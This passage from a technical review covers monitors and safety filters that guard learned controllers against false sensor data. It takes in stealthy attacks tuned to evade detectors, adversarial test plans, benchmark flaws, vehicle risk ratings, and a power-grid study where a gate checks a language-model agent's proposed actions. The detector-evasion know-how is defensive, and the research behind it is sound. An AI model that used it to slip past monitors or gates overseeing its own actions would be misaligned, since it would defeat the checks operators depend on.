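In the first case, the monitor's estimate was 65 times too low when the network left the safe set. The monitor that handed over control whenever there was any ambiguity kept the deviation smallest, but it interrupted the learned controller eight steps earlier than the set-valued monitor.

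The least-squares monitor, which represents current practice, did better than one might expect because it blends true and false readings, so the attack made its estimate less accurate without fully controlling it. But the attack was not designed to defeat this monitor, so the result is little reason to trust it. A monitor that averages the tank's two gauges has the same weakness. If the water is at 1.05 m and one gauge falsely reads 0.80 m, the average is 0.925 m, and the attacker can lower it further by reporting an even lower level.

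The last row shows how a sound design can fail because of timing. The monitor needs several successive readings to calculate the state, and the result is the state at the time of the first reading. The monitor must then use the model to project every possible state forward to the present. If the tank's monitor used three readings and skipped this step, its estimate would be 20 seconds old. At full inflow the water rises 10 cm in that time, so the tank could be overflowing when the monitor calculated a level of 1.00 m.

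A set-valued monitor can miss danger only if the true state is outside the consistent set. This happens if the attacker controls more channels than the designer assumed, or if unusually large noise makes the monitor reject the true state. A monitor that checked every ten seconds and wrongly rejected the true state once in a million checks would do so about three times a year. The designer should include the rate of wrong rejections in the safety case.

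### Why an attacker can still force the fallback

With two gauges on the tank, an attacker who controls one can report 1.01 m while the water is at 0.70 m. The set-valued monitor cannot rule out the higher level, so it closes the inlet and opens the drain. A third gauge prevents this because the two correct readings form a majority. But an attacker who can influence the learned controller could still make it fill the tank past 1.00 m, and the fallback would have to take over because the water really was high. Al-Eryani concludes that no monitor can stop such an attacker from forcing the switch to the fallback.

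The attack now reduces availability instead of safety. If each handover interrupts normal operation for 20 minutes while someone checks the level by hand, an attacker who forces one every hour cuts availability to two thirds. That is usually better than an overflow, and operators can see the interruptions.

Forced handovers can still be dangerous, as with the steep climbs after false terrain warnings. Repeatedly draining a tank could leave a town without water. The designer should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker repeatedly triggered the fallback at the worst times.

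Noise also reduces availability, as the earlier formula for the margin γ showed. In one of Al-Eryani's examples, a consistent set wider than 0.10 would cause unnecessary interruptions. The set was 0.066 wide at a noise level of 0.03 and 0.219 wide at a level of 0.1.

### Safety filters that allow for several possible states

Many safety filters leave a margin for ordinary estimation errors. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* shows that an undetected attacker who controls all the sensors may push the error beyond this margin. The designer can enlarge the margin, which restricts normal operation, or lower the alarm threshold, which causes more false alarms. The designer can also make the estimator rely less on the readings, but its estimates may then be worse when there is no attack. If the threshold is high enough to rule out false alarms, the calculated error bound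 under attack is never smaller than the bound without an attack.

A fixed margin, like the earlier damage bounds, works only for a stable plant, so it does not suit the tank. An unstable plant first needs a local controller that stabilises it without using the readings exposed to attack.

If the attacker controls only some sensors, the filter can check every plausible state separately. The tank's filter let the water rise by at most a tenth of the remaining margin per cycle. If the edge of the safe set is at 1.05 m and the water could be at either 0.75 m or 0.95 m, the limits are 3 cm and 1 cm, so the filter should allow a rise of only 1 cm.

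In 2022, *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* still described provable safety under sensor attacks as an open problem. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, then gave conditions for it in linear systems. If x is the state and u the command, the filter chooses the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies

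H(Ax + Bu) + q ≥ (1 − γ)(Hx + q)

for every plausible x. Here Hx + q is the margin, Ax + Bu is the next state, and γ is the largest share of the margin that the system may use up in one step.

To find the plausible states, the filter tries every combination of sensors that could be giving true readings and keeps the states that fit those readings. Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle with eight sensors, two each for its position and velocity along each of two axes. Three sensors gave false readings. The filter found four plausible states and could not determine which was true, but it kept the vehicle within its limits for all four.

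The number of combinations to try grows from 56 when three of eight sensors give false readings to about 850 million when ten of 40 do. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) proposes a condition that takes less computation to check but is more conservative.

Sometimes no command is safe for every plausible state. If a tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and one gauge shows it almost full while another shows it almost empty, the filter cannot satisfy both limits. When Tan, Sundar and colleagues tested a drone in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), they used a zero-velocity command in such cases. They also extended the method to readings with bounded noise.

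The real drone had to stay inside a six-metre square while one of its eight measurements was false. With an ordinary safety filter, it left the square under three of four attacks. After the researchers switched on the new filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there. The attacks were simple, such as a constant reading or a fixed offset, and did not adapt to the filter. The second set of measurements was an exact copy of the first, so the filter was not tested against the usual disagreement between independent sensors.

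The zero-velocity command also depended on accurate readings. The attack changed only the data sent to the computer running the filter, so the autopilot that carried out the command still had its own correct estimate. If an attacker had falsified that estimate too, the drone could have drifted while it appeared to hover. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to nonlinear systems, which include many real vehicles.

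### Bounding the error of a neural state estimate

When a neural network estimates the state from a camera image, the uncertainty comes from not knowing which image the camera would have produced without the attack. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) assumes that the attacker can change each input to the network by at most ε. At every step, verification software calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on what the network could have estimated from the true image. The method then widens these bounds by the network's ordinary error, which engineers must establish beforehand, to get a box that contains the true state.

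The filter then uses reachability analysis, which determines the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the system safe against the worst disturbances. Engineers calculate a value V for each state in advance, and V is zero or more if the system can stay safe from there. The filter accepts a command u if

V(next state) ≥ 0

for every state in the box and every allowed disturbance. Otherwise it chooses the command with the best worst-case value.

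Rober and colleagues prove that a system that starts in a safe state stays safe under two conditions. First, near the edge of the safe region, changing the command in one direction must help, or at least do no harm, for all nearby states. Engineers can check this beforehand. Second, the box must be small enough for one direction to suit every endangered state in it. The system has to check this while it runs. For example, if the box for a taxiing aircraft reached both edges of the runway, steering away from one edge could send the aircraft over the other.

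Rober and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with runway images of 8 by 16 pixels. An attack with ε = 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft with the filter stayed on it. For a few metres the box extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded a maximum right turn. All 100,000 simulated paths that fitted the observations stayed on the runway.

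In a second simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An ordinary reachability filter failed to keep the vehicle safe, but GUARDIAN kept it safe in all the trials shown. GUARDIAN was more cautious where the landmarks' layout made the estimate easier to distort. A simpler comparison tested GUARDIAN against three barrier-function filters. Two were more conservative than GUARDIAN, and the third broke the safety limit.

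Each step of the taxiing test took 0.032 seconds to calculate on a desktop computer, about a third of the time available. The landmark test took 0.0042 seconds per step because its network was smaller. Calculating V beforehand is a more serious obstacle. With 100 grid points per state variable, three variables require a million points and six require a trillion. The proof is also limited to systems with one command, or systems that engineers can split into single-command parts.

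The guarantee depends most of all on ε. An attacker who replaces the whole image, or covers part of the scene, can change some pixels by far more than 0.021. The true state may then be outside the box, and the proof no longer applies. The method therefore suits systems where an attacker can make only small changes, and the designer needs evidence for that limit.

### Choosing when to trigger and what the fallback does

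A set-valued monitor still needs enough time to act. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) gives the limit for a check that runs before each command:

time for the check ≤ control period − time to decide − time to carry out the command

If the tank's controller takes two seconds to choose a command and the valve takes four seconds to respond, only four seconds of the ten-second cycle remain for the check. A method that tries millions of sensor combinations may not finish in time.

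The designer must also lower the trigger level to allow for whatever can happen before the fallback takes effect. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026) makes this allowance for data queues by adding the most traffic that could arrive during the delay to an upper bound on the present backlog. For the tank, the calculation starts from the highest recoverable level.

| Allowance | Reduction | Trigger level |
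|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.05 m |
| Ten seconds until the next check | 5 cm | 1.00 m |
| Four seconds before the valve starts to close | 2 cm | 0.98 m |
| Estimation error that an undetected attack could cause or conceal | 10 cm | 0.88 m |

The last allowance relies on the hourly manual measurement and the running total of signed residuals described earlier. A trigger level of 0.88 m causes little loss of availability here because the controller normally stops filling at 0.80 m. A system that normally operates close to its limit would lose much more.

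Engineers should measure the delay on the real system. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) measured it for AI agents controlling a mobile network, where delivering a command took about 0.26 seconds and the whole loop took about seven. Most of the delay came from the agents deciding only every five seconds, so faster command delivery would have helped little, although the paper calls delivery the bottleneck.

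Even when the monitor triggers early, the fallback must be strong enough to counter the deviation's growth. In Al-Eryani's simulated network, a deviation of 1 could grow to 1.48 in a single step, so the fallback had to remove at least 0.48 per step to hold the network at its limit. A weaker fallback can recover only from smaller deviations. If the tank's drain lowers the water by 3 mm a second while a hose adds 5 mm, the level still rises 2 mm a second until the tank overflows, however early the monitor triggers.

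The fallback may also depend on the false readings. A fallback that closes the inlet and opens the drain needs no level reading, but one that tries to hold the reported level at 0.80 m would overflow the tank if the gauge read 30 cm too low. A drone or a balancing robot needs sensors even in its fallback, so that fallback must have sensors the attacker cannot reach.

Wrong choices leave different signs in operation.

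| Wrong choice | What operators see |
|---|---|
| Monitor acts on one plausible state | Normal readings and no handover until the tank overflows |
| Monitor hands over at any ambiguity | Frequent interruptions at harmless levels |
| Monitor uses an outdated estimate | Late handovers, especially when the tank fills quickly |
| Trigger level is too high | The monitor works as designed, but the tank overflows while the valve closes |
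| Trigger level is too low | The fallback often interrupts normal filling |
| Fallback is too weak | The handover is on time, but the water keeps rising |
| Fallback uses the false gauge | The fallback seems to hold the water steady while the tank overflows |

### Recovering after an attack is detected

After an alarm, the system can try to continue without the false readings. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, criticise two common approaches. Switching to a robust controller designed in advance can be too cautious and may not suit a new attack. Giving suspicious readings less weight does not identify which sensor is giving false readings.

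Their method estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack and disables those it no longer trusts. Suppose the tank's gauge has a 1% chance of being false, and the detector flags 0.1% of honest readings and 50% of false ones. A single alarm raises the probability to

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 83%

If the probability is neither high nor low, the system can try a command whose effect on the readings should reveal whether the sensor is false. The command must be safe in either case. This works only if the effect of a command depends on the state, so it would not help with the tank's linear model. In tests on an inverted pendulum, the method clearly outperformed outlier-resistant and prediction-based alternatives, especially during long attacks.

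Recovery of this kind depends on alarms, so a stealthy attack may never trigger it. *MDRC* (2026), which restores corrupted traffic data for signal control, explicitly assumes a separate detector. *TRACER* (2026) instead starts recovery when a car's adaptive cruise control departs from rational following behaviour.

Another approach estimates the false part of a reading and corrects for it. *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (Lari, 2025) bases this estimate on the difference between a forecast and the reading, and tests the method on simulated mobile robots. But a real disturbance also makes the reading differ from the forecast. If a stuck valve let extra water into the tank, the correction could hide the real rise from the controller.

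Small errors in recovered data can also add up. *TRACER* warns that recovering a car's speed accurately does not guarantee the right distance to the car ahead. An error of 0.2 m/s changes the calculated gap by 6 m in 30 seconds. *REVIVE* (2026), which restores images from a vandalised camera, advises against treating the restored images as authoritative when confidence is low. The vehicle should then rely on other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or stop safely.

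An independent reference makes recovery much more reliable. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) considers false satellite signals that shift a whole drone swarm's reported positions together, leaving the distances between drones unchanged and therefore useless for detecting the attack. Some drones had a separate absolute position reference, which kept their recovered positions accurate to 0.45 m. Other drones used their distances from these drones to recover their own positions, with an accuracy of 0.56 m. But when all the references drifted in the same direction as the attack, simple detection fell to 12%. Calibrating with data from an attack-free period restored it to 97%.

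The tank's monitor needs a similar reference before it returns control to the learned controller. The gauge may report a safe level only because the attack is still under way, so the fallback should keep control until a manual measurement or the separately wired float switch confirms that the water is low enough.

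## Testing the monitor against an attacker who knows it

Calculated bounds rely on assumptions about the plant and the attacker, and many learned detectors have no such bounds, so designers also need to test the finished monitor. The result means little unless the people attacking the monitor are allowed to study it first.

### A test plan

The evaluator first freezes everything the designer could adjust, including the software version, the alarm thresholds, the trigger level and the fallback. For the tank, these would include the limit of −150 mm on the running total of residuals and the trigger level of 0.88 m. If the designer could change these during the test, the final settings might suit only the attacks already tried.

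The evaluator then writes down what the attackers may read, alter and know. For the tank, they might be allowed to alter the level gauge, read but not alter the flow meters, and know the model and every threshold. An authorised team attacks an isolated copy of the system, adapting its attacks to the monitor and recording every attempt. The next section describes a safety gate for a power grid, which Xia also tested with adaptive attacks.

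For the final test, the evaluator uses starting levels, water demand and sensor noise that neither the designer nor the attackers have seen, and runs each case once. If the monitor fails and the designer changes it, the next test needs new cases, because the old ones have influenced the design.

Evaluations should report the attack's damage and the monitor's false alarms together, as Urbina and colleagues' measure does. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, set the false-alarm rate before seeing any results. At one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

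Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of 100 independent cases ends in an overflow, the true overflow rate under the same attacks could still be about 3%. A monitor that raises no false alarms in thirty days could still average one every ten days. A more skilful team might also find a worse attack.

After a missed attack, the designer needs to know which part of the detector failed. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) distinguishes three causes: an outdated baseline for normal operation, residuals that barely separate attacks from normal readings, and poor use of good residuals. In tests with five detectors and three industrial datasets, always updating the baseline raised the average score only from 0.751 to 0.759, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Updating it only where a preliminary check recommended doing so raised the average to 0.809.

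### Why a stock set of attacks proves little

Replaying a fixed set of attacks takes little effort and can reveal whether a software update has broken something. But designers may have tuned the detector on the same set, and a real attacker can use different attacks. The sets can also be small. Researchers designed 36 attacks by hand for one water-treatment testbed, whereas *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports generating 117,960 from patterns. Even a set that large does not show what an attacker could do after studying the detector.

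The water-testbed trials of Erba and colleagues show that testing with only a stock attack can mislead an evaluator. Their detector coped well with replayed readings from one local controller, but it missed most of the attack when false readings from the same sensors were adapted to the detector.

Results on a standard test set may not carry over to another plant. Blakely tested 11 detectors on recordings from a simulated chemical plant and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the best conventional detector flagged nearly all readings affected by an artificial flow oscillation in the simulator, but only 6% on the real loop. For a drifting sensor, the best neural detector flagged 100% in the simulator and 10% on the real loop. No detector caught replayed readings on either system.

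A detector can perform well on average and still miss one type of disturbance completely. One detector measured only how quickly readings changed, so it could not detect a constant offset on the real loop, although it perfectly separated four other disturbances from normal data. Blakely did not adapt the disturbances to the detectors. The disturbances also only altered recordings, so the study does not show how much physical damage they would have caused.

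### What was wrong with the benchmarks

Researchers often compare learned detectors on public collections of time series with labelled anomalies. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that most series in several popular collections were unsuitable. They solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's collection with a single line of standard code, whose settings they chose separately for each series. This shows that the problems were easy, but not that the line would make a good detector.

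They also found that in some test series, more than half the data belonged to one anomaly, although real anomalies are rare. Some labels were wrong. One Yahoo series contained two almost identical dropouts, but only one was labelled, so a detector that found both would lose marks. Anomalies also tended to come near the end of a recording, which favours a detector that simply flags late readings.

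A popular scoring rule, point adjustment, made weak detectors look even better. If a detector flags any reading during an anomaly, the rule counts the whole anomaly as detected. A detector that flags 3% of readings at random would get full credit for about 95% of anomalies that last 100 readings. For the tank, an alarm that sounded only after the overflow would count as much as one that sounded in time to prevent it. In 2022, Kim and colleagues showed that random scores could match the best published detectors under this rule.

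In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the scores that replaced it. The table shows how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on 250 series, by number of attempts.

| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, which compares detections with the false-alarm rate | 4% | 25% | 60% |
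| VUS-PR, which compares detections with the share of alarms that are correct | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The new scores work reasonably well for a single run, but a researcher who reports only the best of many runs can still make a useless detector look good. VUS-PR is harder to inflate this way because anomalies are rare in these series, so most random alarms are wrong however many runs someone tries. It can still be inflated, and on another collection a random detector succeeded on 25% of series with 41 attempts. Lyu recommends disclosing the number of runs and preferring scores like VUS-PR, but did not test them on data from the main industrial testbeds.

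The data have also improved. Wu and Keogh released an archive with exactly one anomaly per series, so a detector only has to pick the most suspicious place. TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark, corrected inconsistent labels. *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD, drops point adjustment entirely, and criticizes older collections for unrealistic assumptions, including the limit of one anomaly per series. Researchers have not agreed on a single score, and *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposed another in November. All these scores measure how well alarms match labels, which can help rule out poor detectors but doesn't show how far an undetected attacker could raise the water.

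### Choosing which sources to check first

An attacker might control any combination of inputs, and a test team may not have time to check them all. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, published in October, rank the combinations by a margin:

Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ for which uᵀb = 1

Here b lists the changes to the sources the attacker controls, J converts those changes into residuals measured against their normal spread, and u converts the same changes into harm. The margin is therefore the least evidence the detector receives per unit of harm. The team checks the combinations with the lowest margins first.

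For the tank, harm is the amount by which the estimate is too low. A gauge reading 3 mm below the prediction produces a residual of one standard deviation and lowers the estimate by 1 mm, so the margin is one standard deviation per millimetre. If the attacker also controls the flow meters, the prediction can fall along with the reading, which keeps both the residual and the margin at zero. The team should therefore check the gauge and flow meters together before checking the gauge alone.

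The main test used 2,205 recorded cycles of a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Models used the readings to judge the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to single channels. But when the researchers examined combinations of one to four channels, an attacker could slightly change the result without affecting the detector at all in 64.7% of cases. The detector had reduced 85 features of the readings to eight numbers, and a version that used all 85 left no way to do this.

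The ranking also depends on what the readings are used for. When the attacker controlled the same two channels, the margin was more than 400 times as large for the cooler as for the accumulator.

Chebolu and colleagues then tested whether they could find failures sooner by using the margin. A failure was an attack that made a component look healthier than it was without triggering the alarm. There were 94 failures among 680 new cases, spread over five divisions of the data. The table gives the median number found per division.

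| Order of checking | In 10 checks | In 25 checks | In 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| By distance from the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| By possible harm, ignoring the detector | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| By margin | 4 | 9 | 15 |

The margin clearly helps when the team can make only a few checks, but ranking by possible harm alone works about as well. Unlike that ranking, the margin also shows what the detector misses. It does not predict how likely an attack is to succeed, because it describes only small changes around one operating state.

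A team may not need a ranking for this rig. There are 3,213 ways to choose one to four of the 17 channels. At 5.9 milliseconds per simulated attack, trying every combination against all four tasks would take about 76 seconds for one operating state and attack size. Ranking matters more when there are many more channels, or when someone has to inspect equipment for each check.

The margin can also show where a trusted measurement would help most. In a second dataset, a model predicted crop yields from five sources, and six of the 31 possible combinations of these sources allowed harmful changes that the detector could not pick up. Checking the fertiliser figures directly reduced the six to two, and also checking the acreage eliminated the remaining two.

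### How vehicle makers rate the feasibility of an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 is an international standard for managing cybersecurity risks in road vehicles. It is not legally mandatory, according to ISO (2021), but a UN regulation requires manufacturers to assess such risks before a vehicle can receive type approval. Under the standard, engineers combine the impact of an attack with its feasibility to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

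The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility but doesn't prescribe one. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, point out that two of them rate any attack requiring physical access as very low, even if the component is poorly protected. Yet thieves already steal cars by connecting cheap devices to the cars' internal networks.

The third method rates an attack's feasibility by adding up points for the effort it requires. A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) applies this method to two attacks on a lane-keeping system.

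| Factor | Possible points | Attacker has a model of the vehicle | Attacker has only recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–19 | 4 (up to a month) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0–11 | 7 (confidential) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
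| Total | | 21 (low) | 8 (high) |

In simulation, both attacks pushed a car about 1.25 m off course in a lane that allowed 0.9 m on either side, and kept it outside the lane for about nine seconds. No monitor flagged more than 2.4% of readings, compared with 1% in normal operation. Having a model of the vehicle gave the attacker no measurable advantage. Ud din and Ahmed conclude that rating such attacks as difficult because they need confidential design data can understate the risk.

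The jump from low to high is less certain. Only seven of the 13 points come from knowledge of the system, and removing just those would give a score of 14, a medium rating. The other six depend on judgements about time and expertise. The researchers also chose the size of the falsification by checking how often two of the detectors raised alarms, which an attacker without access to the detectors could not do.

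Their second criticism is that the risk value ignores detection. The attack based on recordings received a 5, but so did four cruder attacks that at least one monitor detected easily. They propose

risk = 1 + I × F × E

where I and F are the numerical ratings for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of attacked readings that the best monitor fails to flag. The stealthy attack then scores 4.91, a replay 1.83 and random values 1.01.

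This separates the attacks, but E is a poor measure of protection because one early alarm may be enough to save the car, while any number of alarms are useless after it has left the lane. The formula also gives a replay a lower risk value because the monitors caught one version of it, although an attacker could adapt the attack. Breier and Hou suggest a safer principle for hardware attacks: give no credit for resistance until the required evidence exists. If the same principle were applied to monitors, a manufacturer would lower the risk value only after an adaptive test showed that alarms came early enough to prevent harm.

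A revised standard is probably years away. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. According to DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), a companion document was still a draft in July 2026. It covers the attack feasibility that manufacturers should aim for after adding defences. But the current standard leaves the rating method open, so manufacturers can already take recording-based attacks and test results into account.

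### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put the following questions to anyone who claims that a monitor resists attack.

| Question | Satisfactory answer |
|---|---|
| What could the attackers read, alter and know? | A written list that covers every exposed input. They knew the detector and its thresholds, or there is evidence that real attackers could not learn them. |
| When did the designer fix the settings? | Before the attackers started, with a dated record of the software version and every threshold. |
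| Did the attackers adapt to this monitor? | Yes, and the report gives the time they had, the number of attempts, and evidence that further attempts had stopped increasing the damage. |
| Were the final cases new? | Neither the designer nor the attackers had seen them, and each ran once. |
| Does the report include every run? | Yes, or it states how many runs lie behind each figure. |
| How often does the monitor give false alarms? | A number per day for the whole plant, with its uncertainty, from a long recording of normal operation. |
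| How much damage did the worst attack cause? | The true state stayed within its safety limit, even between the alarm and the response. A calculated bound supports this if the plant allows one. |
| Could a safe and an unsafe state produce the same readings? | Not within the stated attack budget. The calculation gives the smallest response that counts, and the channels do not share a weakness. |
| Where did the test take place? | On the real system or a testbed, or in a simulator that the evaluator has checked against real recordings. |
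| What would make the result out of date? | A list of events that require a new test, such as retraining the detector, replacing a sensor or the publication of a new attack. |

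## A tested case: language-model agents on a power grid

In the tank, one false gauge reading can mislead both the learned controller and its safety monitor. In November 2026, Xia published a test of the same weakness on a simulated power grid, where a language-model agent proposes actions and a gate decides whether to allow them. Such an agent works by calling software tools, for example to read a meter or run a simulation.

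When many solar power systems feed a local grid at midday, they raise its voltage, so the grid operator sometimes caps how much power they may export. In the task, the agent receives a request to raise the caps for a group of systems. Granting the request is safe if every voltage on the grid stays between 95% and 105% of its nominal value.

The gate simulates the request on a model of the grid. It adds the predicted voltage rise to the estimated voltages and approves the request if no voltage would exceed 105% and the readings pass the usual residual tests. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a simpler gate of this kind. A random generator standing in for a manipulated agent made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials, and the gate blocked them all. Rafy acknowledges that this shows only that the software followed its own rule, because the study used the same model to label proposals as unsafe.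 When the real capacity of the power lines was 20% lower than the model assumed, the gate accepted 30% of unsafe proposals.

### How the gate comes to share the agent's mistake

A shared-evidence failure is a wrong approval caused by the agent and its checker relying on the same corrupted evidence. Xia counts one whenever a false reading or record leads the gate to approve a request that breaks the voltage limits. The agent and the gate start from the same false estimate, so their agreement is no evidence that the request is safe.

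Residual tests work only if the operator has more readings than the estimate needs. Netto, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* that metering every point of a grid costs too much. Local grids have especially few spare readings, according to *Robust Matrix Completion State Estimation in Distribution Systems* (2019). Engineers call a reading critical if it is the only source of information about some quantity. The estimator fits a critical reading exactly, whatever its value, so a residual test cannot detect an error in it.

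The solar readings in Xia's grid are nearly critical. If an attacker changes one reading,

change in its residual = (1 − ℓ) × false change in the reading

where ℓ is the reading's leverage, the share of the change that the estimator accepts as real. For the solar systems' power output, the median of 1 − ℓ was 0.010. A false change of 100 kW would therefore typically alter that reading's residual by only 1 kW. An attacker who controls many readings can also make them consistent with one another, as Liu and colleagues showed for larger grids. In Xia's main attack, the chi-squared statistic typically rose by 0.9, whereas it would have had to rise by about 30 to trigger an alarm.

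### The test grid and its 1,654 requests

Xia added 26 solar systems with a total capacity of 8.13 MW to a standard 123-node test grid. In the simulation, the agents and the gates had no access to the true voltages. The operator's model was a separate simulation built from records that could be wrong. After each decision, an evaluator checked on the true grid whether the voltages had stayed within their limits.

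Each of the 1,654 cases was a request to raise the output of two to five solar systems, which the operator had cut to at most a fifth of their available power. Xia sized the requests so that the highest true voltage would be just above or just below the limit. Every safe request would have brought that voltage within 1% of the limit. Of the 147 unsafe requests in the main attack, only 35 would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. These narrow margins make the test hard for any gate, but they also mean that most of the failures were small violations.

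Some cases had correct data, and each of the others had one of eight kinds of corruption. In the main attack, the attacker controls the cloud service that relays data from all the solar systems, and knows the operator's model and readings. The attacker cannot alter the operator's own sensors or the customers' smart meters. In a weaker attack, only the data from the group making the request are false. The other six kinds are errors in records or settings and involve no attacker.

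### Margins, repeated readings and independent meters

With correct data, the ordinary gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. The table compares it with the alternatives under the main attack. Each gate that takes extra readings uses at most four.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
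| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Reads the solar data again and compares them with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Reads the solar data again and rechecks the request | 82% | 18% |
| Reads smart meters and compares them with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Reads smart meters and rechecks the request | 3% | 21% |
| The same, plus a small trial release | 3% | 22% |

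A margin gives limited protection because an attacker who knows about it can lower the estimate further. Reading the solar data again hardly helps, because the attacker sends the same false values. Smart meters are outside the attacker's control, but comparing their readings with the estimate still missed more than half of the unsafe requests. The attack shifted only a few voltages, by amounts small enough to pass for meter error.

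The best results came from using the meters to recheck the request itself, which Xia calls anchoring. The anchored check requires that, at each of the four meters,

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit + tolerance

Suppose the true voltage is 103.8% and false data have lowered the estimate to 103.2%. If the model predicts a rise of 1.5 percentage points, the ordinary gate calculates 104.7% and approves the request. A meter that correctly reads 103.8% differs from the estimate by about twice its normal error, so comparing the two would probably raise no alarm. But the anchored check adds the predicted rise to 103.8%, gets 105.3%, and rejects the request.

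If the request passes, the true voltage at a metered point can exceed the limit by at most the tolerance plus any errors in the meter and the predicted rise. This bound doesn't cover points without a reading, so the choice of meters matters. Xia's gate reads the meters where the model predicts the largest rise. When the gate instead chose the points with the highest predicted voltage, false data could keep it from reading the points at risk, and unsafe approvals rose from 3% to 15%.

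The anchored check rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. An operator whose requests were mostly further from the limit would therefore lose much less availability than the table suggests. Xia proposes running the check only when the gate predicts a small margin. That would be risky, because the attacker can falsify the estimate used to predict the margin. The attack made 22% of unsafe requests appear at least 1% below the limit without triggering the residual tests (see the row for the 1% margin), so those requests would never be checked against the smart meters.

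### Why the same readings helped the estimator less

The smart-meter readings could instead go to the estimator, which already combines all the other readings. Xia compared this approach with the anchored check on new cases, after setting both to reject about 10% of safe requests. The anchored check approved 8% of unsafe requests, and the gate with the improved estimator approved 32%.

The estimator weighs the four new readings against the false ones, which are about as precise and which the residual tests have not detected, so the new readings typically corrected only 16% of the false shift. In the example above, the estimate would rise from 103.2% to about 103.3%, and the gate would still approve the request. Even with 16 meters, the estimator let through 15% of unsafe requests, about the same share as the anchored check did with one meter.

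The estimator did much better when Xia made it treat the solar data as 16 times less precise. It then approved 10% of unsafe requests, and the remaining difference from the anchored check could be due to chance. However, this adjustment requires the operator to know in advance which channel to distrust.

The estimator was a better choice than the anchored check in two situations. When only the requesting group's data were false, the estimator with reduced trust in solar data approved 8 percentage points fewer of the unsafe requests, because it also used many unfalsified readings. When a solar system's automatic voltage control was off but the records showed it as on, the estimator without reduced trust in solar data approved about 6 points fewer.

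In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern in computer security, where language models used reports from four detection tools to judge network traffic. When the independent check was also unreliable, it worked better as a test of the tools' conclusions if two or more tools were wrong, and as one more vote if at most one was wrong.

The anchored check also depends on accurate meters. When the meters had a typical constant error of 0.5%, the check approved 25% of unsafe requests and the estimator approved 66%. With an error of 0.1%, each approved fewer than 1%. Every gate in the comparison was also imperfectly calibrated, rejecting 15–18% of safe requests on the new cases instead of the intended 10%.

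### Attacks adapted to each gate

The earlier attacks targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker study each gate and choose the most promising of 18 candidate attacks before the gate read its meters. The final test used 300 new cases, of which 143 were unsafe.

During development, this exposed a flaw in the anchored check. The meter readings were independent of the solar data, but the model calculated the predicted rise partly from the solar systems' reported output, so false reports could make the predicted rise too small. In the final test, the gate with the anchored check and trial release approved 87% of unsafe requests, and both versions of the estimator approved 98%.

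The repair calculated the rise from the operator's caps, which the attacker could not change. With correct data, this changed the predicted rise by at most 0.004%. After the repair, the attack chosen for each gate got 20% of unsafe requests past the anchored gate, 36% past the estimator with reduced trust in solar data, and 78% past the estimator without reduced trust. Most of the unsafe requests that the anchored gate still approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. Among requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5%, the anchored gate approved 1.7%, compared with 43% for the estimator without reduced trust.

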